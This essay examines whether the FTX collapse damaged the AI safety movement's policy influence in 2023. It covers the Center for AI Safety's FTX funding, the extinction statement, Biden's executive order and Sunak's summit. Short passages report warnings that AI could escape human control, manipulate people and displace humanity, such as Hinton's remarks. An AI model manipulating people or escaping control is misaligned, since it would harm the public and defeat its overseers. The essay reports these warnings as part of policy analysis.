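The most direct attempt to turn the FTX scandal against AI safety was a WIRED essay by Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher in AI ethics. *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) appeared on 30 November, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gebru noted that effective altruism was under scrutiny because of Bankman-Fried, but argued that its influence on AI research had received too little attention and that the movement was driving a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Gebru used the scandal to raise this argument, but would have objected to the movement's role in AI without it.

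Critics returned to the subject when the extinction statement appeared on 30 May 2023. Torres (2023) made the most hostile case, in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*. Torres linked the statement to a group of ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism, and claimed that people who held them provided at least 90% of the funding for the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement. According to Torres, such people mean something unusual by "extinction", because they would accept the disappearance of our species as long as worthy successors, such as conscious machines, replaced it.

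Torres criticised the organiser through its funders seven months after FTX collapsed, so the piece was a natural place to bring up the fraud. But its argument rested on what the funders believed and did not depend on the fraud.

FTX was less prominent in more general coverage. Roose (2023) reported the statement in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* without mentioning FTX or effective altruism. The sceptics in the article thought the technology was too immature to threaten humanity and worried more about biased or incorrect answers. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* relayed complaints about exploited labour, stolen data and energy use. Critics had plenty of arguments about AI itself, and probably felt little need to bring up FTX.

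The critics from AI ethics were also in a poor position to impose a political cost. They wanted governments to act on existing harms, and in 2023 governments mostly responded by adding those harms to the agenda alongside extinction risk. Opponents who wanted no regulation had more reason to discredit the people asking for it, and their heavier attacks began in 2024.

### The Center for AI Safety and the FTX estate

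The Center for AI Safety is the hardest case to explain for anyone who expected the scandal to do political damage. It had taken millions of dollars from FTX, and it organised the extinction statement. The bankrupt company's demand for information about the money became public in the most important week of the year for AI policy.

FTX paid the Center at least $6.5 million between May and September 2022, when Bankman-Fried still ran the exchange, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). After the bankruptcy, a new chief executive, John J. Ray III, began tracing money that had left the company so that creditors could be repaid. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) reports that Ray's team asked the Center to account for the payments voluntarily and that, according to the team, the Center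 refused. A phone call on 22 August 2023 and emails between 2 and 6 October did not produce an accounting. On 25 October the company asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for a subpoena, an order that would force the Center to hand over documents and information.

A request for a subpoena is not an accusation of wrongdoing, since a charity can receive money in good faith and still have to answer questions about it when the donor turns out to be a fraud. But the facts were politically awkward, because an opponent could have said that the world's best-known warning about AI came from a group that had depended on FTX's money and would not explain where it went. Bankman-Fried was on trial in New York at the time, so people would have known who he was.

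The next day Rishi Sunak gave a speech on AI at the Royal Society in London. He read out the extinction statement in full and attributed it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts", without mentioning the Center (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). The press followed his wording, and The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) also credited the statement to hundreds of AI experts. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in the same speech.

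President Biden signed the executive order four days later. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the British government's list of organisations attending the Bletchley summit, included the Center when it was updated on 31 October.

No official or newspaper appears to have used the payments against the extinction statement that autumn. The legal and financial press covered the subpoena, while Sunak's speech was covered by political reporters, who had no obvious reason to read filings from a Delaware bankruptcy court. Nover, writing for a general audience, connected the money to Bankman-Fried and effective altruism but did not mention that the recipient had organised the statement. A critical article in a smaller outlet or a remark in a private meeting could have gone unnoticed, but neither had any visible effect.

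The way the Center for AI Safety had presented the statement probably helped. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and with the heads of the major laboratories. By October the public associated the statement mainly with them. Discrediting the Center would not have discredited Hinton, whose fame did not depend on FTX's money.

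The timing weakens this test. By 25 October officials had largely settled the executive order and the plans for the summit, and neither government was likely to change course over a dispute about documents. If the company had gone to court in early June, while journalists were still asking who was behind the statement, the payments might well have become part of the story. The FTX connection did no visible harm when it surfaced late, but we can't infer from this case how much harm the same facts would have done earlier.

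### Officials

In 2022, lawmakers distanced themselves from Bankman-Fried by getting rid of his campaign contributions. They do not seem to have avoided AI safety groups in a comparable way in 2023.

The Bletchley guest list is the best evidence, because the organisers had to decide whom to be seen with. Besides the Center for AI Safety, they invited two other recipients of FTX money, the Alignment Research Center and Anthropic. The press had reported FTX's payments to both in late 2022, so the British government had almost a year to consider whether inviting them would be embarrassing. It also invited Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder connected with effective altruism. The full list had 46 academic and civil society organisations and several dozen companies, and it included critics such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. A government that was nervous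 about FTX could easily have left the groups with these ties off such a long list, though a place on it does not prove influence.

The list covers one government and one event. Officials can also avoid people quietly, by not asking for their advice or by giving a post to someone else, and no public document would record it. A good survey of officials could have helped detect this, but Rethink Priorities did not sample officials or legislators. Its "elite" groups were educated and well-informed Americans in general. All 535 voting members of the United States Congress could have turned against effective altruism without moving a national poll. A commenter on West's post asked whether anyone planned to study the technology industry, machine learning researchers or academics at leading universities, where more people knew about the movement. West knew of no such plans.

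People in the movement did worry about how officials would react. West relayed claims that people working in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX. West found this plausible, but guessed that effective altruists in policy, like others in the movement, overestimated how much outsiders cared about its troubles. The polling supports West on the general public, but it is much weaker evidence about Washington, where staff have professional reasons to find out who pays for the advice they receive. Politico's reporters were asking who paid for such advice in the autumn of 2023, when they wrote about advisers with ties to effective altruism.

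Even if West's guess is right, the fear could still have done political damage. An adviser who wrongly believes that a connection to effective altruism is toxic may turn down a job, avoid useful colleagues or ask for less than a minister would have granted. The damage would then come from the field's own caution, even if no official had thought worse of the field.

Another commenter, responding to the October 2023 analysis, suggested how damage could go unnoticed when results are good. Suppose the stock market rises by 25% in a year and a company's own sector by 35%, while the company's shares stay flat. The flat price is bad news, because something specific to the company has cancelled out a favourable year. The commenter was describing effective altruism, which had stopped growing just as public interest in dangerous AI took off. The comparison is persuasive when applied to the movement,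 and it makes the scandal's effect look worse than the raw figures do.

AI safety's position in government was different, since its influence rose steeply in the same months. Evidence that the scandal held it back would have to be a measure that officials seriously considered and then dropped or weakened because of FTX. Licences for advanced models and a pause in training are candidates, but both would have been expensive for powerful companies. Sunak also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", because he favoured innovation and doubted that anyone could write good laws for a technology so poorly understood. Those reasons were enough to block both measures even if FTX had not collapsed.

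## ChatGPT and the sudden attention to AI

The simplest explanation of AI safety's gains in 2023 is that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT made AI an issue governments could not ignore, and AI safety advocates benefited because they already knew what they wanted governments to do. If this is right, the FTX scandal mattered little because officials needed ideas about AI too urgently to be selective about who had funded them.

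The explanation depends on salience, which is how prominent an issue is in the minds of the public and policymakers. People can agree that an issue is urgent and still want opposite things done about it, so a rise in salience helps anyone who has a plan, including people whose plans conflict.

### Kingdon's policy window

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed that governments change policy when three largely independent "streams" come together. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (Martino et al., 2026) summarises the model to ask when governments might adopt age ratings for music. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as needing action. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists have worked out, often long before anyone in power wanted them. The politics stream consists of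 the public mood, who holds office, and pressure from organised groups.

When the three streams meet, a policy window opens for a short time. People who have been promoting a proposal, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, then try to attach it to the problem everyone is worried about. A window often opens after a focusing event, a sudden event that draws attention to a problem. Most focusing events are disasters, such as an oil spill or a plane crash. ChatGPT was unusual because it had not hurt anybody, but it let officials see for themselves what AI could do.

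In the autumn of 2022, the White House already distrusted the large technology companies, and AI safety advocates already had some proposals, but few officials saw advanced AI as an urgent problem. On this reading, ChatGPT led more of them to see it that way.

Kingdon's model does not specify how a government will define a problem. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) applies the model to the Arab Gulf monarchies, where governments often defined the problem as a need to diversify the economy and saw AI as part of the solution. A government that suddenly notices AI may therefore decide to subsidise it.

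### The argument and its premises

People who credit ChatGPT with the gains of 2023 rely on three premises:

1. ChatGPT made AI an issue that governments had to deal with.
2. A government that has to act quickly adopts proposals that already exist.
3. AI safety advocates had proposals ready.

They conclude that the gains followed from the release of ChatGPT and owed little to effective altruism's reputation.

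The order of events favours this conclusion. If AI safety's influence had depended mainly on the movement's reputation, the field should have made more policy gains in 2022 than in 2023. But comparing two years can't settle the question, partly because advocacy takes time to work, so some of the field's spending in 2022 may have produced results in 2023.

### How much attention rose

Attention to AI rose on every measure between 2022 and 2023, but by very different amounts. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The polling figures come from Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, a survey of 11,201 American adults. Stanford HAI's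 *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* counts mentions of AI in legislatures and bills in the US Congress, and *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024) gives the number of organisations that lobbied the US government about AI.

| Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI per month on 18 news sites | 132 (June to November 2022) | 842 (December 2022 to May 2023) | Ryazanov and colleagues |
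| US adults more concerned than excited about AI | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (August 2023) | Pew Research Center |
| US adults who had heard a lot about AI | 26% (December 2022) | 33% (August 2023) | Pew Research Center |
| Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 80 countries | 1,247 (2022) | 2,175 (2023) | Stanford HAI |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | 88 (2022) | 181 (2023) | Stanford HAI |
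| Organisations lobbying the US government on AI | 158 (2022) | 451 (2023) | Henshall |

The press reacted most strongly. Ryazanov and colleagues used Google to find articles, and it may favour newer pages, so the true increase could be somewhat smaller. This bias is unlikely to explain a sixfold rise.

Public opinion moved later. Pew's December 2022 survey, taken within weeks of ChatGPT's release, found concern about AI near its 2021 level, which Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) puts at 37%. Concern then rose to 52% over the next eight months. In that period OpenAI also released the more capable GPT-4 and well-known scientists began to warn the public about AI, so the polls cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the warnings. Concern grew from 31% to 47% even among people who had already heard a lot about AI, so the increase was not only due to more people learning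 that AI existed. TechSpot reports that Pew found concern still at 52% in 2026.

In legislatures, ChatGPT sped up a trend that had started years earlier. Stanford HAI says mentions of AI grew almost tenfold between 2016 and 2023, which implies they had already grown about fivefold by 2022. The British Parliament led the 80 countries in the sample with 405 mentions, almost a fifth of the total, followed by the US Congress with 240. The totals depend on which countries are included, and a later Stanford HAI edition that covers 75 countries gives 1,557 mentions for 2023.

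Congress also held many more hearings. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* (2023) describes "a flurry of hearings and briefings" between May and August 2023, and Senator Todd Young said his bipartisan group was visiting hundreds of people. That autumn, a House committee held a series of hearings across its subcommittees, according to a congressional memo (U.S. Congress, 2023).

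The lobbying figures may be the strongest evidence of the new attention to AI, because companies hire lobbyists when they have money at stake and expect the government to act. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted more than 3,400 people lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023, 120% more than in 2022. About 80% of them worked for industries other than technology, such as finance, health care and defence.

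This attention produced few laws. Of the 181 AI bills proposed in Congress in 2023, one passed. In the 128 countries Stanford HAI tracked, the number of new AI laws fell from 39 in 2022 to 28 in 2023. ChatGPT had also drawn in people who wanted governments to do less, and they mostly got their way in Congress. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that lobbyists and lawmakers saw the lack of legislation as a success for the industry's campaign.

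### From the Oval Office to the executive order

In early 2021 Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff, wrote a list of technology problems on a card for Tim Wu, the White House's new adviser on competition. AI was the last item, according to POLITICO's profile of Reed, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. By the autumn of 2023 Reed was chairing White House meetings on AI, scheduled three times a week.

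In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, showed him ChatGPT on a laptop in the Oval Office. Biden had just given Bruce Springsteen a medal and had joked about an old lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware. Prabhakar's team asked the chatbot to explain the case to a first grader, write a Supreme Court brief about it, and turn it into a Springsteen song. They also generated a picture of Biden's dog sitting behind the president's desk. Prabhakar described the demonstration to Steven Levy of WIRED, in an interview republished by Ben's Bites. Biden already knew about AI, but Prabhakar said the main thing that changed in this period was "his sense of urgency".

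On 4 April Biden met his council of science advisers to discuss AI (Ambrose 2023, *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*). When asked whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. Could be" (Fortune 2023).

Reed's view had hardened by then or soon afterwards. That spring he met Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit Reed had helped set up in 2018. They told him the new tools would soon be able to exploit holes in computer code instantly and imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. Harris said society had already fought and lost one battle with AI, over social media. The meeting convinced Reed that the government had to prepare for a world in which people could not tell what was real.

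In May the White House called in the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic and told them to come back in a month with ideas for rules. This directly supports the premise that a hurried government uses whatever proposals it can find, and it shows that officials turned first to the companies. Reed's office worked with the companies on a document setting out what they might accept, and in July the White House announced their voluntary promises on testing. Some critics called the promises toothless. Officials replied that this was what they could get in a month.

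On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023). The witnesses proposed licences and transparency rules, and some senators wanted a new federal agency, according to a memo by the law firm Akin Gump (2023). Courthouse News reported that the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to act on AI before the threats became real.

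Biden, Reed, Harris and Blumenthal all drew this parallel with social media. It probably did a lot to turn interest in a chatbot into a wish to regulate it, because officials who regretted acting too late on social media did not want to repeat the mistake. The lesson suited AI safety advocates particularly well, since they were asking governments to act on harms that had not happened yet. The regret came from ten years of arguments about Facebook, children's privacy and online abuse, and effective altruism played no part in it.

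Biden consulted more people about AI over the summer. He spoke to Barack Obama by phone in June and asked him to help shape AI policy, according to an NBC News report relayed by TheBlaze. The same month he met civil society advocates in a San Francisco hotel and told them to take as long as they needed. At a cabinet meeting, members tried ChatGPT, and one asked it to make a bioweapon, which it could not do. Biden told the cabinet to study a list of questions, including how to classify the power of new AI models.

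Among the officials drafting the order, national security staff worried about China, Russia and terrorist groups, while economic staff feared that other countries would model rules on America's and stifle American companies abroad. In early October Biden told the cabinet that AI would affect the work of every department. On Thursday 26 October, the day Rishi Sunak read out the extinction statement in London, Biden went over the final text with his aides. They had planned for 30 minutes but took 70, despite a mass shooting in Maine and a war in Gaza. He signed the order the following Monday.

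The White House, which needed only the president's signature to issue an executive order, acted while Congress did not. This was partly because Congress had come close to passing a national privacy law in the summer of 2022 and failed. According to POLITICO's profile, that failure convinced people that Congress could not keep up with the internet, so technology policy moved to the White House.

### What moved the president

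On the day Biden signed the order, his staff gave their account of his motives. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes Reed as saying that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard cloned voices. He wanted companies to label anything made by AI, and he worried that scammers would call older Americans and sound like their relatives. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, recalled Biden saying that they could not move "at a normal government pace".

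Reed also described a weekend at Camp David when he and Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried, the film would have given him plenty to worry about. That remark is the closest the staff came to saying that the president was thinking about loss of control.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told much the same story on a Washington AI Network podcast (2024). He remembered Biden saying at the signing ceremony that he had seen a deepfake of himself, could not tell the difference, and had found it catalysing.

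None of these accounts mentions effective altruism, the extinction statement or any AI safety organisation. Staff talking to reporters want the president to look curious and decisive, and they would have had little reason to credit outside advocates even if those advocates had mattered. But the accounts agree with each other, and they fit the order's provisions on labelling and fraud.

Worry about fake voices naturally leads to calls for watermarks, but it is hard to see how it could lead to the main duty that Biden's executive order placed on developers, a reporting rule based on computing power. Biden had asked his cabinet in the summer how to classify powerful models, and by October the order had an answer. ChatGPT explains why he asked, but not where the answer came from.

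### Attention to which dangers?

A bigger problem for the argument is that most of the new attention to AI went to dangers other than extinction.

In the press, the share of articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The total number of articles also grew, so the number using such language rose from about 50 a month to nearly 380. Ryazanov and colleagues had two people read 400 sentences containing this language. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those from after. Much of the increase came from particular abuses such as fraud and cheating in exams. Vague or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to nearly 30% of the sentences, and some of these may have concerned human survival. The study covered articles only up to 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so it includes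 almost none of the coverage that followed.

Senators had other priorities too. At the May hearing, Blumenthal said that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was the loss of millions of jobs, according to HackerNoon's text of the hearing. Akin Gump's memo lists the subcommittee's main concerns as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy, and economic and job security.

A study of Swedish newspapers found the same pattern in a country where politicians were under less pressure to act. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading newspapers for opinion articles on AI from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 that were really about the subject. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians only 14. Three researchers sorted the articles by whether their main argument concerned a concrete near-term risk, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk.

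The number of articles rose sharply after ChatGPT. Most of the growth was in articles about near-term risks, while those about long-term risks increased more modestly. Only 11 articles over the whole period were about long-term risk, and none were by politicians or computer scientists. The writers were mostly mathematicians, economists and philosophers, and one mathematician wrote four of the articles. The sample is small, and only one person seems to have classified each article, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

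The Swedish results support part of the argument. When a technical subject suddenly becomes important, politicians may have little to say about it, which gives outside experts an opening. But although Sweden had prominent academics who warned about the long-term dangers, including the physicist Max Tegmark, their warnings were not enough to get politicians to take up the theme in the newspapers.

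Attention to AI was already very high in April 2023, when British ministers first responded to ChatGPT by announcing a taskforce, mainly as a way to promote British industry. That attention can explain why they funded it, but here too something else must explain why the taskforce had turned to safety by November.

In Washington, the groups worried about other dangers from AI were well organised. Boak and O'Brien report that labour and civil rights groups, both important to the Democratic Party, put significant pressure on the White House to deal with harms that were already happening. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told POLITICO that she and her allies spent the summer trying to keep officials focused on algorithmic bias. On a simple view of policy windows, AI safety should have lost to these rivals, because they had more members, closer ties to the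 governing party, and a 73-page White House blueprint that already set out their principles.

Biden's staff chose to include everyone, so AI safety did not have to beat the other factions. Prabhakar told Levy that they had deliberately covered a broad set of risks, which was why the order was so large. Reed said that he did not need to choose between present and future harms, and that his job was "to lose sleep over both". Politico, quoted by Political Wire (2023), suggested more cynically that the White House was using the order's vast scale to hide tension between Washington's rival AI factions. Givens was "thrilled" with the result.

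Talk of extinction therefore did not crowd out attention to present harms in this case, despite the critics' fears. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that attention to present harms has also held steady or grown in the wider debate. The demand for action on bias and fraud did not push out testing for dangerous abilities either, as the 111-page order had room for both.

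This makes the gains easier to explain, but also weaker evidence of AI safety's standing. A group needs much less influence to get its proposals into a document that includes almost everyone's than to have them chosen over all others, so even a movement with a damaged reputation might get its proposals included.

Not every proposal was politically feasible. Blumenthal said at his subcommittee's second AI hearing that he did not think a pause in AI development was "going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach (2026) studied all six hearings, held in 2023 and 2024, and argues in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that senators had absorbed the technology industry's belief that AI was inevitable. Company representatives made up five of the nine witnesses at the first three hearings, and Leach classes two of the academics as partly from industry.

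But Leach's examples do not show who influenced whom. An executive from the chipmaker NVIDIA said at the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, a metaphor Senator Cory Booker had already used at the first. Senators may have had their own reasons to think a pause unrealistic, such as competition with China. Whatever the reason, leading companies could accept the AI safety measures that governments adopted in 2023.

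### AI policy before ChatGPT

Officials who worked on AI dislike the suggestion that ChatGPT was what made them pay attention to it. Buchanan said on the podcast that the Biden administration "was into AI even before ChatGPT", and that AI had been a priority since 2021. He pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Biden also reminded his science advisers of the Blueprint in April 2023.

White House work on AI had started before ChatGPT, but it was slow and mostly not about safety. The Blueprint, which was mainly about civil rights, took months to get through the White House's approval process and came out late. Prabhakar's account is that the ChatGPT demonstration gave Biden a new sense of urgency about a subject he already knew, which is more plausible than the claim that ChatGPT changed everything or nothing.

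The earlier work makes the premise about ready proposals more plausible, since Biden's order reused the Blueprint. It also exposes a gap in the argument, because a government in a hurry that simply took the nearest proposal would have stopped at the Blueprint, which Biden's own staff had written. His order went further and required companies to report on their largest training runs. Kingdon thought that a proposal survives in the policy stream only if specialists find it workable and acceptable in cost. A reporting rule met both conditions because it affected only a handful of companies, most of which had already promised to run the tests.

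The premises also don't support the conclusion that effective altruism made little difference. AI safety advocates had proposals ready in 2023 only because someone had paid researchers to develop them when hardly any officials were interested, and much of that money had come from effective altruists. FTX's collapse could not undo the finished research or remove the researchers from their jobs.

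## Scientists and company heads as the public voices of the extinction warning

After ChatGPT, officials urgently wanted advice about AI, and a second explanation for the policy gains of 2023 concerns whose advice they trusted. On this explanation, the FTX scandal damaged effective altruism, but most of the public warnings came from outside that movement. The best-known people warning that AI might cause human extinction were prize-winning scientists and the heads of leading AI companies. They did not owe their standing to Bankman-Fried or to effective altruism, so the collapse of FTX gave officials little reason to stop listening to them.

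### Why the speaker matters

A messenger is the person or body that voices a claim in public, which may not be the one that organised or paid for it. Few ministers can judge whether a future AI system might escape human control, but they can more easily judge whether the person warning them knows the subject and has a motive to mislead them. A warning is especially believable when it seems to go against the speaker's own interests, as when a manufacturer says its product is dangerous.

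Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published the classic experiment on how a source's credibility affects persuasion in 1951. They gave Yale students the same articles under different names. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Students given the trusted source changed their minds more often. A month later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

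Experiments on AI risk are harder to interpret because they usually change the message along with the messenger. *Paper Summary*, on AI-risk communication to the American and Dutch public, describes ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after seeing one media item. The items included a video of Elon Musk and a CNN clip of Stephen Hawking saying that AI could end the human race.

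A related test of news items, *AI X-risk in the News*, found that the average estimate rose after every one. The rise was about 9 percentage points for items from CNN and CNBC and about 4 for an article on the Fox News website. The analysis concludes that reputable outlets persuade people more. But the largest rise, 11 points, and one of the smallest, about 4, both came from articles in Time magazine, so the outlet cannot explain all of the difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who is neither a university scientist nor the head of an AI company, wrote the most persuasive article. This result is some evidence against the view that the extinction warning needed a famous messenger.

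The warning's effect seems to depend heavily on how much the audience already knows. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and debate at Harvard about a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The respondents had chosen to attend and were already worried, so these figures are weak evidence about the general public.

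In a survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI specialists read short texts on AI safety. Their opinions also shifted only slightly towards concern, too little to distinguish from chance. Their favourite text was an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Most ministers in 2023 were more like the Harvard newcomers than the specialists, so they were probably easier to persuade.

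The warning is less likely to have had its influence through ordinary voters. Surveys from 2023 to 2025, described in ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*, found that Americans trust AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they worry that AI research has dangerous unintended consequences, which is roughly what the scientists were saying. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children worked best. If the choice of messenger made a difference in 2023, it was probably with officials, some of whom heard the warning in person.

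### From the pause letter to the statement

In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the first of the year's major warnings, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Musk, signed it. The letter described "an out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. Few people at the leading laboratories signed, as Roose noted, which is unsurprising because the pause would have applied to their own work.

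Yudkowsky's Time article came out within days of the letter. He thought a six-month pause was far too short and wrote that, without an indefinite halt, "literally everyone on Earth will die". Krueger (2023) recalls in *Facing AI extinction* that when a reporter put that line to the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, she could not suppress her laughter.

In early May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, saying he wanted to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT and almost all modern AI. He told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that machines cleverer than us would have learned how to manipulate people from our books. They might keep humans around for a while to run the power stations, he said, "but after that, maybe not". STV News'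 *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reports that he was not sure there was a solution. Given his work in the field and his departure from Google, reporters could hardly dismiss him as an outsider or accuse him of promoting his employer.

The statement on extinction followed on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, gathered the signatures and released the text. David Krueger, then an assistant professor of computer science at Cambridge, later told Canadian parliamentarians that he had initiated the statement. He said extinction risk had been taboo for most of his career among AI researchers, who feared for their jobs if they raised it.

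The whole statement is one 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories do not say how likely extinction is, when it might happen or how AI would cause it, and they do not ask any government or company to do anything in particular.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the organisers kept the statement short because a long list of remedies would have diluted the message. He wanted to unite experts who agreed that the danger was serious but disagreed about its nature and what to do about it. He also hoped to correct the belief that only "a handful of doomers" were worried, since many people had privately told him of their fears. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some of the industry's leaders. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers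 said that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might help.

The sentence was so short that signatories could interpret it differently. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, signed it and then explained on his blog that he had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and had paid little attention to the word "extinction".

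More than 350 people had signed by the day of release. The Center checked each signature by email or personal contact. Its press release and its list of signatories show how broad the group was:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) |
| Turing Award winners | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Martin Hellman |
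| Authors of standard AI textbooks | Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig, Ian Goodfellow, Andrew Barto |
| Builders of famous systems | David Silver (AlphaGo), Ilya Sutskever (the GPT models) |
| Philosophers | Peter Singer, Peter Railton |
| Public figures | Kersti Kaljulaid, former president of Estonia; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |

The Center for AI Safety also pointed to signatures from AI professors at Chinese universities and from specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was the most prominent scientist who did not sign.

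The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists its signatories' jobs but not their ties to any movement. Peter Singer, whose writing on charity inspired effective altruism, appears as a professor at Princeton. Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, also signed. A reader who did not already know these names would have seen a list of academics and executives.

### Downing Street, March to June 2023

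In late March 2023, the British government's white paper on AI regulation listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence as one example of a "high impact but low probability" risk that a central unit should monitor. Ministers thought it would be "premature" to take specific regulatory action on large language models because it might stifle innovation, but suggested that the government might one day require reports on models above a certain size, measured by computing power. The Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, cites a Politico headline of 29 March that mentioned both Britain's light-touch approach and Musk's alarm about AI.

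Dragoș Tudorache, who was steering the European Union's AI law through the European Parliament, thought the pause letter had changed Sunak's mind. He said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) that everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel" before it. This is a little unfair, since ministers had written about long-term risk in 2021. The dates also fit his account of Sunak poorly, because ministers still meant their AI taskforce mainly to help British industry when they funded it in April, a month after the letter.

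The clearest change came on 24 May, six days before the extinction statement, when Sunak received Altman, Hassabis and Amodei together in Downing Street. The joint account they issued that day, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Eight weeks earlier, ministers had treated such threats as a matter for a monitoring unit.

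Sunak has since described this meeting as the "particular moment that led to the summit". In *AI's Mythos Moment*, a 2026 episode of Tools and Weapons, the podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, he recalled the three men telling him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected and brought new risks that political leaders would have to deal with. He thought about it overnight and told his staff the next day, "We need to do something about this." Some of them doubted that Britain could organise a new kind of global summit in six months. Their doubts suggest that the summit was Sunak's own decision and not something officials were already planning, which makes the meeting more important.

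TIME's account of the meeting is different. Two people with knowledge of it said that after a polite talk about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the risks himself. He asked why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the statement matching that description was not published until 30 May.

The simplest explanation is that Sunak or his advisers had seen the statement early. Roose reports that the organisers first showed it to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and that employees of several major laboratories then signed it. The company heads could easily have signed by 24 May, and news of the statement could have reached Downing Street. The pause letter is a poor alternative explanation, since it had few signatures from the leading laboratories.

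TIME's sources, who spoke more than a year later, may also have merged two conversations. They say Sunak invited the three men to the November summit during that same meeting, but he remembers thinking of the summit only afterwards. Either way, the official record shows that extinction was under discussion before the statement was published. Its publication therefore cannot have started the change in Downing Street, though the people who signed it may have done so.

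Who raised the subject is harder to settle. Sunak's version makes the companies look responsible, while the version in TIME makes Sunak look perceptive. *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026) reports that he now has advisory jobs at both Anthropic and Microsoft, which is a reason for some caution about how he remembers Amodei's part. The dates still support his main claim, since the joint account of 24 May mentions no summit and he announced one two weeks later.

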